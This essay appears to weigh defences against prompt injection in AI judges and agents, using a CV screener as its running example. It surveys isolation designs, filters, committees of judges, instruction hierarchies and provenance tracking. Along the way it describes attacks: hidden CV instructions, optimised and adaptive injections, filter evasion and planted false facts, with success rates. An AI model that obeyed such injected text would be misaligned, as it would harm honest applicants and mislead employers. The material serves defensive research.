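*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that an agent is secure under any plan if, when it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Security here is relative to a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure if an attacker can use it to tell apart only those secrets that some input to the reference agent would also tell apart. The Isabelle proof assistant checked the proofs. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model's choice of when to obey does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages.

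Removing an agent's tools after it has read hostile text can be too late. If the agent reads a hostile email and then a secret while it still has its sending tool, it can send the secret. One model could both use tools and judge CVs, provided that the software removed the tools before the model opened a CV. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every call also passes the test, so an engineer has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

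Context minimisation deletes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and then has the model write a reply from the query's results. The message can still influence which offers the query finds, but the model doesn't see the instruction when it writes the reply. An employer could use the same method for letters to job applicants, with one model call reading the CV and choosing a label, and another writing the letter from the label alone.

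### Four designs for a CV screener

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to an assistant that ranks candidates and answers questions about them. They start with a design that puts the recruiter's request, the job requirements and all the CVs into one prompt. This takes the least effort, although the model may struggle with more than a few dozen CVs. It also offers no security guarantees, so any applicant can write instructions in their CV telling the model to rank them first or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company.

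Their next design uses retrieval by similarity. A model writes search queries from the request and the job requirements, and retrieval software returns the CVs that match best. No language model reads the CVs, so an instruction in one CV has no effect on the others. An applicant can still rise in the ranking by imitating the job advertisement. The hidden lists of skills that Zhang and colleagues found in most of their flagged CVs would probably be effective at raising a CV's ranking, since they add matching words without giving any instruction.

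Recruiters may also want a summary of the best candidates' strengths and weaknesses. If a model writes it from the top CVs, injection becomes possible again. Fewer CVs reach the model, but an attacker can tailor a CV to the public job advertisement to make sure it is among them.

The map-reduce design allows more flexible criteria. A model writes the criteria, and an isolated model reads each CV and returns either a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience and level of education. Ordinary code can then sort the results. If $s_i = f(x_i, C)$ is the score of CV $x_i$ under criteria $C$, then changing $x_j$ can change only $s_j$, so the other candidates stay in the same order relative to one another.

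An applicant can still use a hostile CV to raise their own score, which affects other applicants when interviews are limited. If the employer interviews ten candidates, an applicant who fakes their way into the top ten pushes out whoever was tenth.

This isolation also requires point-wise judging, because in pair-wise or list-wise judging, text in one CV could affect how the judge rates another. An engineer who wants direct comparisons could use isolated models to turn the CVs into fixed fields and another model to compare the fields.

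The last design adds a summary written by a privileged model that never sees the CVs. This model sees the request and the job advertisement and writes a template, such as "candidate X is the best because they have Y more years of experience than the others", along with a short program to calculate Y. Isolated models read the top CVs and supply the numbers. A hostile CV cannot change the wording of the template, but it can make the model reading it report twenty years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the recruiter the passage behind each number. Getting a good template might also take the recruiter considerable work.

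### What the reader may pass on

These designs depend on restricting what the reading model can send to the next component. An output with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A string of 100 characters typed on an ordinary English keyboard can carry about 657 bits, which is enough for an attacker to include a command. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, which is too few.

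*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to a system that runs software agents. When an agent needs to know whether a bug report describes a particular fault, a program gives the report to a fresh model with no access to the agent's files or the network. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", with anything unexpected counted as "unclear". The report's author can therefore pass at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits to the agent per question, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more. This limits how far an attacker can steer the agent, but the answer can still be wrong. A hiring decision needs only one bit, so isolating a judge is not enough to make its score trustworthy.

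L3M also contains a model judge that reviews risky commands before they run. The judge returns "safe" or "wild", and the software ignores any tool calls in its reply. If the judge gives no verdict or can't be reached, the command counts as "wild". On 37 programming tasks, reviewing a command added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds, and did not detectably change how many tasks the agent solved. The tasks included no attacks, so they do not test whether hostile text could fool the judge. Eisenach and colleagues treat the review as an extra safeguard and rely on capabilities to limit what agents can do.

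Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow a quarantined model to send only whole or decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could spell out a message. A very large number could do the same, so it makes sense to limit the range of each number too.

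This approach has been tested on three agents. The shopping agent's quarantined model gives each product review two scores out of ten, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for relevance. The acting model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. A hostile review can manipulate the quarantined model into giving it full marks, but one such review will barely move the median of a large group. An applicant usually submits only one CV, so a CV screener has no other scores to offset a false one.

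In the agent that fixes software bugs, a planner that never sees the bug report writes three possible repair plans, using a list of suspicious places in the code. A judge reads the report, compares the plans in pairs, and returns only the number of the best one. A hijacked judge could choose the worst plan, but it could not write a new one.

Attack success fell to zero for all three agents, from 31.7% for shopping, 63.0% for scheduling meetings and 98.9% for fixing bugs. The shopping and scheduling agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the bug-fixing agent solved 45.0% of problems, down from 68.3%, because written bug reports contain details that fixed categories leave out. Jacob and colleagues do not count misinformation as prompt injection, so an attacker may still be able to mislead the acting model with false values.

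Recruiters often want a written reason for a score. The judge writes this rationale after reading the CV, so hostile text in the CV could make it repeat an instruction there. If another model then reads the rationale to compare finalists or draft a letter, the instruction reaches a model that was supposed to be isolated from the CV. The controller can avoid this by giving other models only a variable name for the rationale and showing the text only to the recruiter. It should also remove links and images, because Willison warns that displaying an image can send private data to an attacker through the image's web address. Having the judge choose from a fixed list of reasons is safer still. Even with these measures, a persuasive but false rationale could mislead the recruiter.

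Some systems that use Willison's terms do not follow his rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model writes a free-text summary for the model that holds the tools. The quarantined model is prompted to summarise factually and ignore any instructions, so the defence depends on that model resisting the attack and is closer to detection. The agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) is stricter. Its quarantined model returns only values of fixed types, which appear to the acting model as redacted variables. When the system blocks an action, it returns a fixed explanation that never quotes untrusted content, so an attacker cannot send instructions through an error message.

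### Short hints in Twin Agent

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover the usefulness that fixed types lose. Its Explore Agent reads everything but cannot carry out privileged actions. Those are left to a Safe Agent, which cannot see untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a short hint about what to do next. It can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it needs to mention only what is missing.

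Let $T$ be the trusted material, $U$ the untrusted text and $I_t$ the Safe Agent's history at step $t$. An ordinary agent chooses its action from all three. In Twin Agent, the Explore Agent $\pi_e$ writes a hint $H_t$ of at most $b$ characters, and the Safe Agent $\pi_s$ chooses the action $A_t$:

$$H_t = \pi_e(T, U, I_t), \qquad |H_t| \le b, \qquad A_t = \pi_s(T, H_t, I_t)$$

Untrusted text can affect the action only through the hint. The system truncates or blocks hints that are too long, and a detector screens the rest for injections. Hu and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot write a hint short enough to fit, innocent enough to pass the detector and persuasive enough to control the Safe Agent. Unlike a fixed list of labels, this defense relies on the strength of current models.

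Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on bug-fixing problems with GPT-5.2, the model Jacob and colleagues had used for the same kind of work. The table compares the two studies, along with a version in which Hu and colleagues allowed no communication.

| What the acting model receives | Problems solved, undefended → defended | Attack success, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% → 0% | 97.0% → 0% |
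| Numbers and fixed labels | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |

The studies used different problem sets, with 180 problems for the fixed labels and 232 for the other two rows, so small differences mean little. But hints clearly preserved much more of the agent's ability. On AgentDojo, the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, although the average over all four areas hardly changed.

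The attacks in the table did not adapt to the defence. Hu and colleagues then used another model to write hostile hints and improve them over 100 rounds. They added text to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints, and in a separate test it did so every time. *ORBIT*'s free-text summaries may have the same weakness. In the full test, hostile hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 problems, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of the total). When the researchers reran those 11 problems five times each, no attack succeeded. This suggests that success depended partly on chance, so attackers who can keep trying might still get through.

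Longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. With hints limited to 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee. It would do little to protect a hiring verdict, since "advance this candidate" is only 22 characters and fits within either limit.

### Approving exact bytes

L3M also separates whoever writes a file from whoever runs it. The idea comes from computer memory, where an operating system can let a program write to an area or run code from it, but not both. In L3M, a writer can edit a file but not run it. A gate approves the file by recording its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact bytes. An executor can run only the approved bytes and cannot change them. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

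In the simplest case, an agent writes a file of build commands and a human approves it. L3M hashes the file along with the scripts its commands use, and stores the hash where no agent can alter it. Two agents can divide the work similarly, with one building a program and the other running it. Text that hijacks the builder can make it produce a harmful program, but the builder cannot run that program. The builder still needs a sandbox, because building software can itself run code.

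Dongol gives an example of an approval that is too broad. A user approves a reply to an email, which permits the agent to send one message with any contents. A hostile email makes the agent send private data before the reply. That uses up the approval, so the system blocks the user's reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, the agent can't send anything else. Even then, an attacker who can see when the message is sent may learn whether the private data matched the reply.

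A judge's verdict can fail as Tymshare's files did, because the name and the permission are separate and someone can change what the name refers to. Suppose the recruiting software records that candidate 4417 scored 85, and the candidate then uploads a different CV. If the software looks up the score by candidate number, it will apply the old verdict to a document that the judge never read. The software should store the CV's hash with the score and check that the current CV matches it before booking an interview. The record should also identify the job and the scoring guide, since a good score for one job does not justify an interview for another.

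The recruiting software should attach these details itself, because it knows which CV it sent. If the judge returned both a candidate number and a score, hidden text in a CV could make it return a rival's number with a score of zero. The software should also keep the text it extracted for the judge. A recruiter who opens the approved PDF may see an ordinary page, even though the judge also received instructions in white text. The PDF's hash would match, and only the extracted text would show what the judge read.

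## The case for making the judge harder to fool

The main argument for detection is that hidden text in a CV can still change the judge's score even when the reader is separated from the actor. Separation protects the judge's tools, but the employer runs the judge to get the score.

Detection also doesn't need a separate policy for each task, so an employer could put one filter in front of a CV screener, an essay marker and a code reviewer. Some filters barely affect performance in ordinary use, while the restricted channel that Jacob and colleagues built made their bug-fixing agent much less useful. And AI developers keep making their models harder to fool, and Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of models suggests that an employer can become safer by switching.

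### How often attacks on judges succeed

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 papers and selected 45 on the security of model judges. Some of the attacks they describe happen before anyone uses the judge. In one experiment, an attacker who poisoned 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score the judge gave the attacker's own model. In another, small edits to the scoring guide cut a judge's accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9%. The judge still did well on the usual validation tests, and independent evaluators rated the edited guides above the originals. A job applicant could not normally carry out either attack, but a dishonest supplier or employee could, and a filter that inspects CVs would miss both.

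Other attacks are contained in the text that the judge assesses. The table gives the survey's main results for these attacks. The underlying studies define success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Type of attack | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Short phrases that work on many judges | Up to about 70% success |
| Injections written by hand | Up to about 40% success |
| Injections optimised by software | 89% to 99% success on average |
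| Surface changes that hide unsafe content from a safety judge | 12% fewer detections on average; one judge's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% |
| Empty answers submitted for a reward | Judges wrongly accepted up to 80–90% |

The optimised injections also transfer between models. Injections prepared on Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. An applicant could therefore refine an injection on their own computer and submit a single CV.

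The survey also reports some encouraging results. Retraining a judge on empty answers marked as wrong reduced false acceptances to nearly zero, while its judgments stayed about as good as GPT-4o's. Changing only the task template moved a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Short phrases are also less effective at fooling a judge that compares two texts than one that scores a single text.

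That last result conflicts with the map-reduce design, which requires the judge to score each CV alone. Comparing CVs may help little against a skilled attacker, since the optimised injections in the table targeted judges that choose among candidates.

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested attacks and defences. They tried four types of attack on five judges, using 50 examples from each of four tasks: predicting human preferences, rating answers to search queries, comparing chatbots and reviewing code. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

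| Judge | Direct command | Distraction | Disguise | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

A direct command takes no skill to write, yet it worked about 30% of the time on the most resistant judge. Success rates also varied by task. Automated search succeeded in 68.7% of attempts when the judge was predicting human preferences and 51.8% when it was reviewing code, perhaps because code gives a judge something more definite to check.

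These rates probably overstate the danger to an employer today. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations old, and the definition of success includes changes that hurt the attacker. The paper's margins of error are also too narrow. For a rate of 57.5% in 200 trials, it gives a margin of 4.2 points, but the usual formula gives about 7, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Filters

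A filter inspects a text before the judge reads it. Maloyan and Namiot built three. The first searches for phrases common in injections. The second is a small language model that they trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts to tell the two apart. The third measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

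Here $p$ is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. Text produced by optimisation software often has high perplexity because it reads like gibberish, while formulaic text has low perplexity. The filter flagged both extremes and documents whose perplexity changed sharply from one passage to the next.

The table shows how often attacks got past the filters. An attack that gets past a filter still has to fool the judge. The last row shows how many attacks would get past all three filters, calculated as if the filters' misses were independent.

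| Filter | Direct command | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Known phrases | 32.1% | 63.7% |
| Trained classifier | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| Perplexity | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| All three together | 18.5% | 42.1% |
| All three, if their misses were unrelated | 5.8% | 25.1% |

Combining filters helped, but much less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest, because they tended to miss the same attacks. An employer buying a second filter should therefore check which attacks it catches that the first one misses.

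Filters also flag honest text, and this matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 1% of them manipulate their CVs, the rate that Zhang and colleagues found. A filter that catches 80% of the manipulated CVs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 80 dishonest applicants and 198 honest ones. The employer would need a person to review the flagged CVs, because rejecting them automatically would turn away more honest applicants than dishonest ones.

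### Committees of judges

A committee gives the same text to several judges and takes the majority verdict or the median score. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a committee of five different models cut the success rate of automated search to 26.8%, and a committee of seven cut it to 19.3%. Direct commands succeeded 18.7% of the time against the committee of five and 12.4% against the committee of seven. These were the best results of any defence in the study, though an employer using the larger committee would have to pay for seven judgments of every CV.

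In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) justifies committees of judges partly by Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a typical juror, and adding jurors makes it more accurate still. If an attack fools each of seven judges 20% of the time, independently, it fools a majority only about 3% of the time.

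The theorem implies that a committee of weak judges is easier to fool than a single one. If an attack fools each of seven judges 73.8% of the time, as automated search did with Gemma 3 4B, it fools a majority about 92% of the time. Maloyan acknowledges that Gemma 3 4B does not meet the theorem's condition and credits the committee's improvement to mixing different kinds of models. The thesis puts that improvement at up to 55 percentage points, but only over the weakest judge. An employer already using Claude 3 Opus would gain about 24 points.

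A committee of judges may also be easier to fool than tests have shown. If automated search fooled each of the five judges in the earlier table independently at the rate shown, it would fool a majority of them about 66% of the time. The measured rate for five models was far lower, at 26.8%, most likely because the attacker had optimised the text for one model and it worked less well on the others. When Maloyan and Namiot tried text optimised for an open model on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, it succeeded 35.2% of the time. An attacker who knew which models were on the committee could optimise against all of them together and would probably do better.

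### Marking text and ranking instructions

A developer can also help the judge distinguish the employer's words from the applicant's. Spotlighting marks trusted and untrusted text with special markers and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the original request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Both add little overhead and need no retraining. But both depend on the model treating trusted and untrusted text differently, and Ye and colleagues found that models often fail to do so.

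Training can make the model give the labels more weight. Under an instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a document or a tool's output. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. StruQ, a research system, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. Meta SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

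Making the judge harder to fool suits it better than adding a filter does. A filter can only block a CV, let it through or cut parts out of it. A well-trained judge could read a CV that contains a hidden command, ignore the command and score the rest fairly.

These methods look very effective on standard tests. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AGENTCAP, attackers succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

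### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Those figures come from attacks written without the defence in mind, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences this way. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content.

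In all their automated attacks, software repeatedly proposes a hostile text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. The table shows how these attacks worked against nine of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks text or repeats the request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
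| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the results | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the calls presumably came from the document rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection. The attackers found texts that caused the harmful call only on the first run, so MELON missed them.

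Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively beat the defence every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. People may therefore still beat a defence that survives automated testing.

A defender of filters could object that these attackers had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and their search had access to each filter's confidence that a text was hostile, whereas a job applicant would see only a rejection letter. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, and that nobody should call a system secure if a day on rented hardware can break it. That standard is fair for a guarantee, but it doesn't help an employer estimate how many applicants would go to the trouble. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated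 attacks.

Later work has made strong attacks easier to run. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeded. Against a strong defence, almost every early attempt fails, so the model has little to learn from. PISmith keeps it trying varied texts and gives extra weight to its rare successes. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, ordinary training produced a 5% success rate on the first try, and PISmith raised this to 87%. With ten tries, it succeeded almost every time. These results are averages over 13 benchmarks, twelve of which were not used in training. The attacking model had trained on only 100 examples from one question-answering dataset.

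A researcher who used only the weaker attack would have seen 5% rather than 87% and concluded that Meta SecAlign was nearly secure. Tests of other defences can mislead in the same way.

Agents built on newer models resisted attacks better, but broader training helped the attacker against them too. On AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases when allowed ten attempts. Adding examples from a second benchmark to the attacker's training raised those rates to 52% and 75%.

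The same research group compared eight defences in *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The fixed attacks in the table below combine several well-known tricks. The adaptive attack rewrites its text based on the result of its last attempt. Usefulness is the average score, from 0 to 100, on ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Defence | Usefulness | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
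|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 25% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer, PromptArmor and PIGuard reduce ordinary performance only slightly, but adaptive attacks beat each of them at least 79% of the time. The defences that did better against adaptive attacks reduced ordinary performance more. Attention Tracker blocked nearly everything, including most of the honest text. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. DataSentinel scored 99 on one set of short passages and 13 on one set of long ones, so an employer would have to test a filter on real CVs before relying on it.

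*PISmith* and *PIArena* both used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded in most cases, and such a model can be fooled. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 98. Nasr and colleagues, who warn about this problem, checked all their successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo avoids the problem by checking whether the harmful action took place.

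*PIArena* also includes a test that is especially relevant to judges, in which the attacker plants false facts in a document but gives no instructions. This produced the attacker's chosen answer 81% of the time with no defence, 81% with PIGuard and 58% with SecAlign++. Only Attention Tracker stopped these attacks, but it also rejected honest documents on that dataset. Geng and colleagues explain that a defence cannot tell whether a statement is true without an outside source to check it against. Most of the manipulated CVs that Zhang and colleagues found also used false facts without instructions.

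### What developers report for recent models

AI developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many of these results come from tests by Gray Swan, a security firm. The figures below are as reported in two Decoder articles (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*); two VentureBeat articles, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8; Digital Applied (2026); and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

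| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
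| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Instructions hidden in content | Average per attempt | 2.94% to 3.77% |

The trend supports the view that better models will solve much of the problem. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts in a third of cases. Against Opus 5, released in July 2026, they succeeded within fifteen attempts in one case out of fifty, although Gray Swan's tests may have changed in between. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Other developers' models did worse on the test that Opus 4.5 took, with attack success rates as high as 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *PIArena*, simple attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

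Newer models may do better still. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November.

These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending data or running a command. An attack on a verdict can be much subtler. A judge that would never send data to an attacker might still give 80 to a CV that deserved 70, and its output would look normal. Better resistance to injection probably makes judges better, but a developer would have to measure changes in scores to know by how much.

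### What a low rate is worth

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more than 95% of single attacks, but an attacker with 100 tries got through 63% of the time. That figure would have been 99% if every try had the same independent chance of success, so some scenarios seem to resist almost any attack while others fail quickly. An attacker who can choose the scenario will look for the weak ones, and the average rate is a poor measure of how hard those are to find. Attackers never got through to Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but they usually did in the graphical interface.

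A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might try, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2.3%. Attackers also keep inventing methods that no test includes.

Operators can make repeated attempts harder by counting how often a filter flags text from the same account or network, then slowing or blocking the sender. This works best against attacks that need a lot of practice on the target. GCG, a widely used optimisation method, makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, according to Nasr and colleagues, and few operators would miss 256,000 queries from one applicant. Operators can also withhold feedback. The adaptive attack in *PIArena* makes one kind of change after a filter blocks its text and another after the model ignores it, so an employer can make the attack harder by sending the same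 reply in both cases. Neither measure helps much against someone who practises on a downloaded model and submits one finished text.

Supporters of detection reply that nobody has to rely on a single defence. Getting past a filter, a well-trained model and a monitor unnoticed takes more skill and time than getting past any one of them. VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser tests from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that Opus 5's training, together with probes for injections and a protective mode in the company's coding tool, brings the success rate to about zero. Maloyan reports a proportionally smaller improvement from layered defences, from 90% to between 15% and 25%.

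But layers can fail together. The three filters in Maloyan and Namiot's study overlapped heavily, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several filters combined. Safeguards that greatly helped Opus 4.8 in a browser had lowered Opus 4.6's attack success rate in the graphical interface only from 78.6% to 57.1% after 200 attempts. Layers hinder an attacker most when they work in different ways and the attacker cannot practice against all of them at once.

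Whether making attacks harder is enough depends on how much damage one success can do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants try to manipulate a CV screener. If the attack works 70% of the time, 70 of them get an undeserved score, and if it works 2% of the time, two do. That is a very large improvement for the other applicants, and limiting the judge's tools could not have produced it. But if one successful injection can make the judge email the whole applicant database to a stranger, two successes are about as bad as 70. The same is true of some verdicts, since a judge that reviews changes to a bank's software has to approve only one malicious change for the attacker to get in.

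## The case for tracking what untrusted text has influenced

Capabilities stop an attacker from making a deputy act on something the attacker has no permission to use. But a deputy also needs its own permissions, and capabilities do not stop an attacker from influencing how it uses them. Someone who cannot choose which file a program writes to may still control what it writes there. Supporters of a third approach therefore want the system to record which sources have influenced each piece of data and check that record before any protected action. Computer scientists call this information-flow control and have studied it since the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for software agents, explains that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone".

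### What counts as a confused deputy

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks. They wanted to test the claim, which goes back to Hardy, that capabilities prevent such attacks.

Their model of a computer is a set of memory locations, each with an owner. Several programs run one after another with different levels of authority, and one of them belongs to the attacker. A program may write to a location only if its authority is at least as high as the owner's. The attacker wants to change certain protected locations. The system is free from confused-deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for each of them:

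- The attacker has no effect on the location's final value, which is the same whatever program the attacker runs.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly, without using the deputy.

In symbols, let $v_c(r)$ be the final value in location $r$ when the attacker runs program $c$ alongside the deputy, and let $w_c(r)$ be the final value when the attacker runs $c$ alone. For every attacker's program $c$ and every protected location $r$, the definition requires:

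$$\big[\,v_{c'}(r) = v_c(r)\ \text{for every } c'\,\big]\quad\text{or}\quad\big[\,w_{c''}(r) = v_c(r)\ \text{for some } c''\,\big]$$

If a customer tells the compiler to write debugging output to the customer's own file, the request meets the second condition, because the customer could have written the same text there. A request to overwrite the billing file meets neither condition.

### Three attacks that capabilities miss

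Rajani and colleagues start with a simplified version of the compiler, in which the attacker names a protected file as the output file. Access lists allow this attack, but capabilities stop it, as in Hardy's proposed repair.

In their next example, which they call a value attack, the deputy reads a location the attacker can change and copies its contents to a fixed, protected location. If the attacker writes 42 to the first location, the protected one ends up containing 42, without the attacker needing to name it or hold a capability for it. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, where the web server is the deputy.

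The attacker can also influence what a deputy writes without supplying the value. Suppose the deputy reads a true-or-false setting that the attacker controls, then writes 41 to a protected location if the setting is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, but the attacker chooses which one it writes.

The last attack depends on what is in memory when the programs start. One of the attacker's locations already contains a capability for writing to a protected location. The capability system stops the attacker from reading or using this capability, but the deputy has enough authority to read it and uses it to write a value the attacker has chosen.

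In the compiler attack, the attacker has to give the deputy a reference to the target. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation. In the other three attacks, the deputy already has the capability, either in its own code or in memory, and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. They call this implicit designation. Capabilities prevent only attacks that use explicit designation. An attacker who uses a CV to persuade a judge to record a higher score is using implicit designation, because the judge already has permission to record scores.

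A defender of capabilities could object that this definition covers more than Hardy meant. Tymshare's compiler wrote to the wrong file, whereas a program that copies a stranger's number into the right file has a different fault, which its programmer could fix by checking the number. That is a reasonable point about the definition, but capabilities still leave the second fault in place, and it is much harder to fix with checks in a language model than in a program that copies a number.

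### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if the system meets two restrictions. No program with more authority than the attacker may have a capability for a protected location written into its code, and no such capability may be in memory at the start. A deputy could then get such a capability only from the attacker, and the capability system ensures the attacker never has one.

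The proof works because nobody ever writes to a protected location, so a payroll program, for example, could not update the payroll. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make their programming language useless for "almost all practical purposes". The theorem supports withholding any capability that a model judge can do without, but it doesn't help with permissions that the judge needs for its job.

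The paper's version of a capability system can also be too strict. It checks every value that a program reads or computes, and halts everything if a program obtains a write capability that it has no authority to use. If the attacker's program tries to obtain one, the system also stops the deputy, even if the deputy is harmless and would only have written the number 1 to a fixed location.

### Tracking copies and choices

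To prevent more attacks, Rajani and colleagues attach to each value a provenance label that records which sources have influenced it. The label is the lowest level of authority among the owners of all the locations that the program read to compute the value. Before a deputy writes to a protected location, the system checks the labels on both the value and the capability, and it refuses the write if either came from a location that the attacker could change.

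This stops the value attack, because the copied number carries the attacker's label. It also stops the leftover-capability attack, because the deputy read that capability from the attacker's location. But it misses the choice between 41 and 42, because both numbers are part of the deputy's code and so carry trusted labels.

Full provenance tracking catches this by also labelling the point that the program has reached. When the deputy makes a decision based on the attacker's setting, everything it does as a result gets the attacker's label, even writing a fixed number. The system restores the earlier label when the program leaves that branch. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every attack covered by their definition, with no restrictions on the programs or the initial contents of memory.

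| Attack | Access lists | Capabilities | Tracking copies only | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker names a protected file as the output file | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
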